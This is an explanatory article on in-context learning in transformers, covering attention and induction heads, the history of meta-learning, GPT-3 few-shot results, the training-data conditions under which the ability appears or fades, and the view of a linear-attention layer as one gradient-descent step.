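# Learning inside the context window: what transformers learn without changing their weights, and how far it resembles learning over time

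## What does it mean for a model to learn without changing its weights?

In-context learning happens when a trained language model uses material in its input to do a task better, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. The material can be worked examples, instructions or documents, and the improvement disappears when it is removed. The term comes from OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested a single unchanged model on dozens of tasks by describing each task in text.

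In most machine learning, a program improves because training changes its parameters, and the changes last. Whether in-context learning, which leaves the parameters unchanged, should also be called learning, and how much of ordinary learning it covers, depends on how it works.

### Weights, activations and attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. When the model runs, it combines the input tokens with the weights, layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. The weights are the same for every user, while the activations change with the input. One run of the network over its input is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for each possible next token. To write a paragraph, the model picks a token, appends it to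 the input and runs again.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design built around an operation called attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reads the query as a request, the key as an address and the value as the content stored there. The network compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of all tokens up to and including $i$, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values in those shares:

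$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + \dots + e^{s_{ii}}}, \qquad o_i = a_{i1} v_1 + \dots + a_{ii} v_i$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ for token $i$, $a_{ij}$ is the share computed from it, and $o_i$ is the resulting average. Each key has $d$ entries, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores in a workable range. The shares $a_{ij}$ are often called "attention weights", which is misleading because they are activations that the network computes afresh for each input. A layer runs several of these operations, called "heads", in parallel. One kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

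Later tokens need the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software stores them in the KV cache rather than recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with every token. During in-context learning, whatever the model has taken from the examples so far has to reach later tokens through this cache.

Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of ordinary text, and a loss function measures how little probability it gave to the token that came next. Gradient descent then finds which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the size of the step. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens this way, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Fine-tuning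 continues the process on a smaller dataset, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for one task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a reward scores them, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. All these stages are in-weight learning. Afterwards, developers normally freeze the weights and deploy the model.

### An invented rule

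Suppose someone makes up two labels, "pelk" for things that float in water and "dorn" for things that sink, and gives a model this line:

> cork: pelk, anchor: dorn, driftwood: pelk, brick: dorn, coin:

A model that continues with "dorn" has picked up the rule from four demonstrations. Nothing in its training text connects "pelk" with floating, so the link must have come from the line. The weights don't change, but at the last colon the forward pass can use the keys and values of everything before it, including information about which label stood next to which word.

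In this example, the model had already learned what floats during pretraining, and the demonstrations only attached a new label to that distinction. Four demonstrations also leave other rules open. Cork and driftwood both come from trees, so "pelk" could just as well mean plant matter. "Coin" doesn't separate the two rules because a coin fits neither, but "ice" would, since ice floats and isn't plant matter.

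In Zhao's notation, the context is a list of pairs $C_n = ((x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n))$, followed by a new case $x_\star$, and a predictor $T_\theta$ with fixed weights $\theta$ gives the answer $\hat{y}_\star = T_\theta(C_n, x_\star)$. This description alone is very loose, because every language model's output depends on its input, and a model that responds differently to "cork" and "coin" has not necessarily learnt anything. Zhao claims more specifically that a prompt can present a learning problem, in which the model has to infer a hidden rule from a finite set of examples and apply it to a new case. Fine-tuning on the same four pairs would instead produce a new $\theta$, and the two labels could then appear in the model's answers to any user.

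### Learned learning algorithms before GPT-3

The idea that a network with frozen weights can learn is about thirty years older than the current dispute. It began with recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a set of activations, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) built on a 1990 paper by Cotter and Conwell about "fixed-weight" learners, whose weights encode a learning algorithm and whose looping signals hold what the network has learnt about the current task. They added the idea that every recurrent network is already a fixed-weight learner, though a terrible one when its weights are random. Ordinary gradient descent on the weights can therefore improve the learning algorithm.

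This works because of the training data. Ordinary training uses many examples of one function, but Younger and colleagues used many functions, one after another. At each step they gave the network the current input and the correct answer to the previous one. They withheld the current answer because the network could simply have copied it to the output. To get a low error on such data, the network must quickly work out from past inputs and answers which function it is currently being trained on.

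Their simplest set held the sixteen Boolean functions of two arguments, such as AND, OR and XOR. After training, the error jumped each time the function changed, then fell again within about ten steps. If the inputs are random and equally likely, all four possible input pairs take a little over eight steps on average to appear, so a learner could hardly have been sure of the function much sooner. *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, the sister paper by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001), reports a harder case, quadratic functions of two variables with six random coefficients. The network needed 35 examples to approximate a new function. Six exact points would be enough in principle, but the network was not given the form of the function and had to rely on what its 5,373 weights had captured in 25,000 passes through the training set. Of the designs they compared, only the long short-term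 memory network (LSTM), which has special cells for holding a value over many steps, learnt to learn at all.

Younger and colleagues also looked at what those cells contained. In the Boolean network, four units held a binary code for the sixteen functions. In a network trained on a family of functions with three parameters, the cells held three continuous values. Setting a binary code looks more like picking an entry from a list than learning something new, and the same suspicion applies to language models today.

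In all of this work the network received the right answers. In 2016 two groups had networks learn from reward instead. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown odds and must balance trying arms out against playing the one that seems best. They trained an LSTM on 20,000 two-armed bandits, each lasting 100 pulls, and gave it its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. Then they froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new bandits. It lost less reward than two standard hand-designed methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, though it did not match the Gittins index, the optimal solution for problems of this kind. Without the reward input it performed no better than chance, which is good evidence that it was using the outcomes of its own choices. The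 published curves average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run was presumably worse.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, arrived at nearly the same method. The name refers to a "fast" reinforcement learning algorithm trained by a "slow" one. The network's weights hold the fast algorithm, and its activations hold that algorithm's current state. According to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the weights update only once every several episodes, while the hidden state adapts throughout. On bandits with five arms and 100 pulls, the network collected 78.7 units of reward on average, against 78.3 for the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it fell behind the Gittins index, 438.9 to 463.7. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins player, and it reached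 the Gittins level. So the network could carry out the better algorithm, but the slow outer training had failed to find it. They also tested the method in randomly generated mazes, where the agent used what it had learned in one episode to reach the target in the next.

### GPT-3 and the growth of the context window

The researchers discussed so far deliberately built in this learning by training models on a family of related tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-3 just to predict text, and it developed the ability to use demonstrations as a result. Brown and colleagues described pretraining as an outer loop that changes the weights, and in-context learning as an inner loop that runs within the forward pass. They called this arrangement structurally most similar to RL².

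Their test had three conditions, all with frozen weights: an instruction only (zero-shot), one demonstration (one-shot), and as many demonstrations as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened as models got bigger, which suggested that larger models make better use of their input. With demonstrations, GPT-3 scored about 30% on the question set Natural Questions, up from 4% for its predecessor, GPT-2.

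The results were very uneven, though. After seeing demonstrations, GPT-3 recovered about 67% of words that had stray symbols inserted between their letters, but only 0.4% of words spelled backwards. It also did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The most quoted demonstration involved made-up words. After a definition of "whatpu" as a small furry animal and a sample sentence, the model received definitions of five more made-up words and wrote a sentence for each. All five sentences were plausible, if sometimes clumsy. For example, to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 wrote about two people who "screeghed at each other" and then went for ice cream. Brown and colleagues reported every sentence and ran each prompt only once, but five sentences are too few to measure how reliably the model can use a new word.

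A transformer can also store far more of what it learns in context than the recurrent networks could. The bandit network of Wang and colleagues had only 48 hidden units for this. GPT-3 stores a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each in every one of its 96 layers, so each token adds about 2.4 million numbers to the cache, and a full window adds nearly five billion. The record of each demonstration also stays available separately, whereas a recurrent network must combine them all into one state of fixed size.

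The limit is the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. GPT-3's held 2,048, roughly 1,500 English words. By the mid-2020s developers were reporting windows of hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens, and Google researchers had run retrieval tests of up to 10 million tokens on Gemini 1.5. A window of one million is almost 490 times the size of GPT-3's and would hold between 5,000 and 50,000 demonstrations of the same length. Longer windows require much more computation because standard attention compares each token with every earlier one. The number of comparisons therefore rises with the square of the length, increasing about 240,000-fold between 2,048 tokens and a million. These window sizes are upper bounds on what a model can use. A retrieval test checks whether the model can find an item in a long text, which is much easier than learning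 from all of it. The effective context length, the length up to which a model still uses its input well, is often shorter than the advertised window.

Still, a million tokens can hold a small company's handbook or the full log of a long working session, so some researchers now argue that a long enough context could substitute for continual learning, in which a model gains knowledge and skills after deployment without losing those it already had.

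### Five features of learning over time

Learning in people and animals over days and years has several features, and a system can have some of them without the others. Five of these features make the comparison with in-context learning more precise.

1. Performance rises with experience. This is the easiest to measure: plot the score against the number of examples or attempts and see whether it climbs. The TriviaQA figures pass, on a short curve.

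2. What the learner gains was not there before. A rising score does not establish this, since demonstrations may only show which of many familiar tasks is wanted. Brown and colleagues saw a spectrum here. They thought that made-up words were probably learnt from scratch, whereas translation must have come from pretraining, with the demonstrations serving to call it up.

3. Later learning builds on earlier learning, as Spanish makes Portuguese easier. Wang and colleagues cite a definition of meta-learning that comes close to this: on average, an agent improves faster on each new task than it did on past ones. In their own system, however, that speeding-up happened during training, in the weights. Once the weights were frozen, every new bandit began from the same blank state.

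4. The learner finds things out by its own trials. The bandit and maze networks did. GPT-3's few-shot tests involve nothing of the kind, because a person has already supplied the right answers.

5. The result persists. Duan and colleagues kept the hidden state from one episode to the next in the same maze and cleared it before a new one. A language model's activations likewise last as long as the session, unless someone saves the text or the cache and loads it again.

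Authors weigh these features differently, often according to what they want from a model. A developer choosing between a long prompt and a fine-tuning run may care about little besides the first. Someone who wonders whether a model could grow into a job over a year, as an employee does, will look at the third and fifth. Persistence hardly matters to someone asking whether the forward pass contains a real learning algorithm.

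Some people reserve the word "learning" for changes to the weights. By that definition, the frozen bandit network did not learn, although it beat Thompson sampling, and we need another word for what it did. Younger and colleagues used the word more broadly, writing that their networks "can learn without changing any of their synaptic weights." Brown and colleagues were more cautious. They put quotation marks around "learning" when they described GPT-3's curves, and said they were taking no position on whether the model learns new tasks or recognises patterns from its training. The fifth feature supports the narrow definition, because a weight change outlasts the session by default. The second supports it less well, because fine-tuning can also bring out an ability that the model already had from pretraining.

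## Why does training on text prediction produce a learning procedure?

Younger and colleagues had to keep switching the function to make their network learn within its activations. OpenAI didn't do this for GPT-3, which it trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text. But in ordinary text, what a model has to learn also changes from one document to the next. A novel has characters whose names may appear in no other book, and a software manual may define an abbreviation on page 3 and use it for the next two hundred pages. A model can't learn these from other documents, so it will predict the rest of the text better if it can pick them up from the document itself.

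### Later tokens are easier to predict

The loss on token $x_t$ is $-\ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, measured in nats. It is zero when the model was certain of the right token. An ideal predictor never does worse on average with more preceding text, because it could always ignore the extra text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a real model gains by taking the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. Early in training this score is below 0.15 nats. It later settles at roughly 0.4, which means the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (taking a geometric average).

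This is a much looser notion of in-context learning than the few-shot tests of Brown and colleagues. The language and type of document are usually clear by token 50, so the score leaves out the easiest gains, but it still counts a repeated surname in the same way as a newly inferred rule. Small and large models both score about 0.4 nats, whereas the benefit of demonstrations in the GPT-3 tests often grew with model size. Olsson and colleagues point out that large models start from a lower loss, so an equal reduction is harder for them to achieve. That may be right, but the mismatch is still a reason not to treat the score as a measure of few-shot ability. Their texts were 512 tokens long, so the score doesn't measure what happens after thousands of tokens.

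### An induction head, step by step

The simplest known circuit that produces this kind of gain is the induction head, which works with another attention head in an earlier layer. For example, the text could be "Mr Quill sneezed. Mr", with each word and the full stop counted as one token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | Quill | sneezed | . | Mr |
| Preceding token, copied in by the earlier head | none | Mr | Quill | sneezed | . |

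The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 2 then encodes both its own token, "Quill", and the token before it, "Mr".

In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, "Mr". It forms its keys from the copied information in the bottom row of the table, so the query matches position 2. The product $q_5 \cdot k_2$ is therefore large, the share $a_{52}$ is close to one, and the output $o_5$ is almost equal to $v_2$. That value carries "Quill", which raises the probability of "Quill" as the sixth token.

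The weights hold only the matching and copying operations, not anything about Mr Quill. These operations apply to any pair of tokens, so after A B ... A, the model predicts B. If the text had contained "Mr Quill" twice and "Mr Bell" once, attention would spread over all three places, and the prediction would favour "Quill" by about two to one.

One layer isn't enough for this, because a head scores a position by comparing the current token with what that position holds, and without an earlier layer, position 2 holds only "Quill". The rule can also make predictions worse. Olsson and colleagues compared a model before and after it acquired induction heads, using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. The model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at completing the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

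### The evidence that these heads do the work

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, the in-context score jumped and induction heads appeared within the same narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. For large models, that is perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. The change left a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which is unusual because that curve averages over many different tokens. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and hardly any in-context gain.

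The timing alone didn't show cause and effect, so the team also intervened. They changed the architecture so that each key became an adjustable blend of the current and previous tokens' keys, which gives a single layer the information it otherwise lacks. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The team also removed individual heads from small models at test time. In the smallest models, which have only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of the in-context gain.

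The case is weaker for large models. The paper has no removal experiments on its full-scale models and describes its evidence there as correlational. It does give examples from a model with 13 billion parameters, where some heads that copy random sequences also do more abstract matching. One translates between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence whose translation should come next. Another works on lines that follow one of four templates, such as a month followed by an animal, each with a number as its label. On a new line, it puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same template. These heads make it plausible that "find something similar and predict what followed it" accounts for a lot of few-shot learning, but a few chosen heads can't show how much.

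Later theoretical work on networks far smaller than a language model supports and explains the abruptness. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reduced the circuit to two numbers, the strength $\delta$ of the attention to the previous token and the strength $\beta$ of the matching step. Each is nearly useless without the other, so in a rough calculation the main gain comes from their product, $\beta\delta$. When both are near zero, increasing either one barely lowers the loss, so the loss plateaus. Two tiny regularities in the data slowly push $\beta$ and $\delta$ upwards. Once both are large enough, the exponentials in the attention formula dominate and the loss drops sharply. The theory predicts that without the short-range regularity, $\delta$ should grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. Gibson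 and colleagues observed this when they removed that regularity. The theory also implies that longer training sequences delay the circuit's formation, roughly in proportion to $N/\log N$ for sequences of length $N$ in the simplest version of training.

The suddenness seems to depend on the exponentials in standard attention. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed only the previous-token step, in a one-layer network trained to copy. With standard attention, the loss fell suddenly when the training set reached about 300 sequences. With linear attention, a variant that leaves out the exponentials, the copying pattern emerged gradually.

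### Which training data produce the ability

A transformer can represent an induction head whatever its training data, but it doesn't always learn one. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied the data and kept everything else fixed. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight labeled drawings followed by a query, a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict.

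Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels in its weights. In some sequences, the query's character also appeared three times among the eight examples, so the model could instead copy the label from the context. Chan and colleagues call these sequences bursty, by analogy with words that are rare overall but appear in clusters when they do occur.

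Two tests then separated the strategies. The first used characters that were not in the training set and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so the model had to learn the labels from the context. The second used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the examples, so the model had to rely on what was stored in its weights.

More bursty sequences in training increased in-context learning and reduced in-weight learning. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, had the same effect. With more characters, each one appears less often, so its label is harder to memorise, but copying the label from the context works just as well. Giving each character several possible labels and using more varied drawings also increased in-context learning. Chan and colleagues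 were surprised that a harder recognition problem favoured in-context learning, but the extra difficulty hurt memorisation more than it hurt in-context learning.

In most of these runs a model had only one of the two abilities. Language models have both, and a skewed distribution partly explained how. In a Zipfian distribution the frequency of the item at rank $r$ is proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$, so a few items are very common and most are rare. At $\alpha = 1$, close to the value for natural languages, the network memorised the common characters and also learnt new ones from context.

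Recurrent networks of the same size never got above chance on the in-context test, even after a broad search over training settings. Recurrent networks can learn to learn, as the LSTM of Hochreiter and colleagues did, but the function in that LSTM's training data kept changing, so memorising a single function could not work. In this experiment it could. The comparison therefore shows that transformers acquire the ability from a much weaker incentive.

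### How many different tasks are enough

Burstiness makes the context useful for prediction, but a model can use the context only to choose among stored answers. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found a setting in which they could distinguish this from learning a new answer from the context. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. The model sees up to 16 pairs of an input $\mathbf{x}$ and a target $y = \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$, and predicts the target for each new input. Training used a fixed set of $M$ such tasks, with fresh inputs and noise every time.

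Two ideal predictors serve as yardsticks. One knows the $M$ training tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the examples so far:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \, \mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)} \cdot \mathbf{x}_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The other predictor has no list of tasks and fits $\mathbf{w}$ from the examples alone, using ridge regression, $\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}$, where $X$ and $\mathbf{y}$ collect the inputs and targets seen so far. The list-based predictor is the best possible on the training tasks but does badly on new ones. Ridge regression is the best possible on new tasks drawn from the same bell-shaped distribution.

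With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the list-based predictor and could not solve new problems. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Further training on the same tasks brought the model closer to the list-based predictor when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, but closer to ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. With 32,768 tasks, this happened even though the model had already seen each one about 3,900 times in the standard run.

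The list-based predictor still has the lowest training loss at that point, so the model can solve new problems only because training does not fully minimise this loss. Consistent with this, larger models in the paper needed more tasks to reach the threshold, presumably because they could store more of them, and weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold.

The test problems are "new" only in a narrow sense, since each is a linear regression in eight dimensions with the same kinds of inputs and noise as in training. The figure also doesn't carry over to language, where nobody has a good way to count the distinct tasks in a corpus. At most, the result suggests that the variety of tasks in a corpus matters separately from the amount of data.

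Gibson and colleagues found the circuits behind a similar split. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ different Markov chains. Each chain was a random process with ten states in which the next state depends only on the current one. When $K$ was large, the network formed an induction head and predicted from how often each state had followed the current one in the sequence so far. When $K$ was small, it formed a circuit called a task recognition head. This circuit averages information about all neighbouring pairs in the sequence into a single vector that identifies the chain. A later layer uses the vector to read out that chain's stored transition probabilities. Replacing the vector with one from another chain's sequence made the network predict according to that other chain.

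So the induction head isn't the only way for a frozen transformer to adapt to its input, and you can't tell from a falling loss over the sequence which circuit is responsible. In these small networks, the outcome near the boundary, at about 94 chains, depended on which circuit predicted better early on, because that circuit received more of the later updates. The boundary roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the formation of the induction head, and rose roughly tenfold when they sped up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the chain.

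### Why the ability can fade

Chan and colleagues had stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the setup with only bursty sequences and trained for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the in-context test peaked and then fell, while in-weight learning slowly improved. The training loss kept going down, so it did not reveal the decline in in-context learning.

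The model lost its ability to learn in context even though every training sequence could be solved by copying from the context, without memorised labels. Deeper networks didn't prevent this. More characters, or a moderately skewed distribution, delayed or slowed the decline. Singh and colleagues also replaced the drawings with the numerical representations of tokens from the LLaMA language models, and in-context learning again faded whenever it had appeared. The most effective remedy was a penalty on large weights, which seemed to remove the decline altogether.

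The Markov-chain networks showed a related pattern. Those trained on between about 94 and 7,000 chains first learnt to predict unfamiliar chains, then gradually shifted to memorising the training chains. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above 7,000 the network can no longer store the chains reliably, so it keeps the general solution. They describe the temporary generalisation as a stage on the way to overfitting. That seems fair for their networks, where memorising gives the lower loss, but it fits the Omniglot case less well, because there the context contained everything needed.

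Singh and colleagues suggested that the two strategies compete for the same circuits. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that they also cooperate, and gives a small mathematical model of two strategies that do both during training. Gibson's circuits show one way this could work. The induction head and the more accurate version of the task recognition head both need a first layer that attends to the previous state, so progress on that layer helps both.

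The 2025 model also led to an experiment on when in-context learning fades. In-context learning forms faster, but over long training the data favour a strategy that relies on the weights. When the researchers made the examples in the context match the query, this advantage disappeared and in-context learning persisted. Presumably, an exact match makes copying as accurate as it can be, so memorisation can improve on it very little.

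Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, trace the conflict between the two kinds of learning to the activations. In their Omniglot networks, good in-weight learners grouped the query drawings by character, while good in-context learners grouped them by the label given in the context. It was hard for one set of activations to do both. A modified architecture that encodes the examples and the query separately achieved both kinds of learning on their synthetic tasks. If they are right, the competition is partly due to the standard design and is not an unavoidable result of learning in context.

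It is uncertain how much of this applies to language models. The in-context score of Olsson and colleagues stayed level to the end of training, but it combines so many behaviours that it could hide the loss of one. Unlike 1,600 characters repeated for millions of steps, text also has a long tail of rare items, and new documents keep introducing names and conventions that the weights could not have stored. The risk of losing in-context learning would be greatest for small models trained for a long time on repeated data, the case Singh and colleagues warn about.

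### Do longer training windows bring more of it?

If models learn to use context because it helps them predict, training on longer stretches of text should strengthen that ability, since there is more context to use. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) argue in *Information Abundance Paradox* that longer windows also have a drawback. They trained models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, keeping only books of at least 65,536 tokens. They changed only the length of the training window between runs.

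At all four model sizes, performance rose with the length of the window up to a point and then declined. It peaked at around 2,048 tokens on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and on multiple-choice questions that models had to answer from memory. For plain language modelling, the best window was around 8,192 tokens. The runs with longer windows used more computation, because attention requires more as the window grows, so a lack of computation can't explain the decline.

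These tests contained no added context, however, so they measured what the models had stored and how well they handled short inputs, not in-context learning. A lack of training on short inputs could also explain at least part of the result. With a window of 65,536 tokens, only about 3% of training predictions have fewer than 2,048 tokens before them, while the benchmarks use short inputs. Uzunoglu and colleagues report evidence that the best window depends partly on the length of the test items.

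Their fine-tuning experiment is better controlled. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, with eight documents before each question. None, four or all eight of the documents were on the question's subject. At test time the documents supported the right answer, supported a wrong one, or were absent. Models trained with more documents on the subject did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but they did worse with no documents, and wrong documents misled them more often. Because the number of documents was constant in training, the difference must have come from their relevance and not from the length of the text alone.

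The proposed explanation is that context can replace information in the weights. Let $\mathcal{I}_k(\rho)$ be the least information about a task that the weights must hold for a model with window $k$ to keep its average error at or below $\rho$. For any longer window $m$,

$$\mathcal{I}_m(\rho) \le \mathcal{I}_k(\rho),$$

because the model with the longer window could discard the extra tokens and do whatever the other one does. This is almost true by definition. It establishes that the weights could hold less, and whether training actually ends up there is an empirical matter.

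Some of the other experiments suggest that it often does. Each transformer layer has a feed-forward block besides attention, which processes every token separately and has been linked to stored facts in earlier research. With relevant documents in the input, training pushed these blocks to change relatively less and attention relatively more. When Uzunoglu and colleagues let only the feed-forward blocks change, the models performed better without documents. When they let only attention change, the models made better use of correct documents, but wrong ones misled them more easily.

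The effect depends on the task. In small models trained on artificial tasks, longer lists of demonstrations made the models rely more on context for bit and string operations, but made no difference for arithmetic modulo 10 and little for a letter-shifting cipher. Reliance grew in the tasks where using the demonstrations appeared easier than learning the rule in the weights.

All of the pretraining evidence comes from models of at most 750 million parameters and a single corpus of long books. Today's large models train on far more varied data, so their best window could be much longer or the decline much smaller. The fine-tuning results make it likely that informative context in training increases a model's reliance on context, but reliance is a poor measure of the ability to learn, because a model that repeats a wrong answer from a document also relies heavily on its context. To test whether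 longer windows bring more in-context learning, someone would have to train models that differ only in window length and compare how fast they improve with demonstrations of an unfamiliar task.

### In what sense is the ability spontaneous?

Researchers often call in-context learning "emergent", and nobody designed GPT-3's training to produce it. But the training objective rewards a model for using earlier tokens to predict later ones, and human writing is full of local names, definitions, lists and repeated formats. The training text is therefore, in effect, a very large, unorganized collection of small learning problems, and attention makes solutions to many of them easy to find.

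A large network trained on a lot of data will not necessarily learn in context. Chan's transformers did not when trained on evenly distributed data, and those of Raventós and colleagues could not solve new problems after training on too few tasks.

The origin of the ability also affects which features of learning over time we should expect it to have. Next-token training rewards a model for using what came earlier in the same window, which creates direct pressure for improvement with experience, the first of the five features. It doesn't reward the model for keeping that information once the next document begins, so it creates no direct pressure for persistence. A model that only predicts text also never chooses which example it sees next, so pretraining offers at best records of other people's trial and error.

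## Which learning algorithm does the forward pass carry out?

An induction head can only predict a token already in the text. Suppose the context pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and then gives 3. The natural answer, 6, appears nowhere in the context, so a model that gets it right must have calculated it. Most research on such calculations uses linear regression problems like this one, because statisticians know the best method for each version and how large its error should be.

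### Linear regression as a test case

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters only on regression problems. The set-up resembled that of Raventós and colleagues, but the hidden list $\mathbf{w}$ had 20 numbers instead of eight, the labels had no noise, and every sequence used a new list. Twenty input-label pairs therefore determine $\mathbf{w}$ exactly, after which least squares, which picks the $\mathbf{w}$ with the smallest total squared error, makes no mistakes. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 pairs and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1.

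The model's training had used 32 million hidden lists. Picking the best of them for each test problem would still have given an error of about 0.2, so the model wasn't looking up a stored answer.

Transformers trained on other families of problems learnt other methods. When only three of the 20 numbers in $\mathbf{w}$ were nonzero, the trained model beat least squares and roughly matched Lasso, a method designed for that case. Another model, trained on decision trees, learnt unseen trees from 100 examples much better than standard tree-fitting algorithms did. Because Garg and colleagues trained a separate model for each family, their results show that a transformer can acquire a learning algorithm suited to its training problems, but not how general any one model's algorithm is.

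Several methods may achieve low error, so low error alone doesn't identify the method. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, therefore looked at cases where the textbook methods disagree. With eight unknowns and fewer than eight pairs, infinitely many values of $\mathbf{w}$ fit the data perfectly, and least squares by convention takes the smallest. A 16-layer transformer's predictions matched those of this smallest solution. When the labels were noisy, its predictions matched ridge regression, which pulls $\mathbf{w}$ towards zero, with the strength of pull that minimises expected error at each noise level.

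The predictions of a one-layer model were closest to those of a single step of gradient descent, although the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. So transformers may not all run the same algorithm, even for one simple task.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read quantities from the activations. The probes could recover the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, $X^\top \mathbf{y}$, from about layer 7, and the least-squares solution from about layer 12. A textbook procedure would compute them in that order. This evidence about the mechanism is only suggestive, because later layers may not use the information that a probe finds.

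### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

The most explicit proposal for the mechanism comes from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. It starts from the ordinary loss for linear regression on $n$ pairs and the gradient step that lowers it:

$$L(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i - y_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

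If $\mathbf{w}$ starts at zero, the first step gives $\mathbf{w} = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\mathbf{x}_i$. The prediction for a new input $\mathbf{x}_q$ is then

$$\hat{y}_q = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_q = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_q).$$

This is attention with keys $\mathbf{x}_i$, values $y_i$ and query $\mathbf{x}_q$. The layer compares the new input with each earlier one and adds up the labels, weighting each by how closely its input matches the new one. The attention has to be linear, meaning it omits the exponentials. The layer's trained weights only need to select the right part of each token and multiply by $\eta/n$. They contain nothing about the particular problem, and the network never has to represent $\mathbf{w}$ explicitly.

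For the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3, and $\eta = 0.2$, the first layer computes $\frac{0.2}{2}(2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 3$, which is half of the correct answer, 6.

A second layer can take another step because the first layer also updates the examples, subtracting from each label the value that the new $w$ gives for that example. After the first step $w$ is 1, so the labels 2 and 4 become the leftovers 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same formula to these leftovers and adds the result to the prediction.

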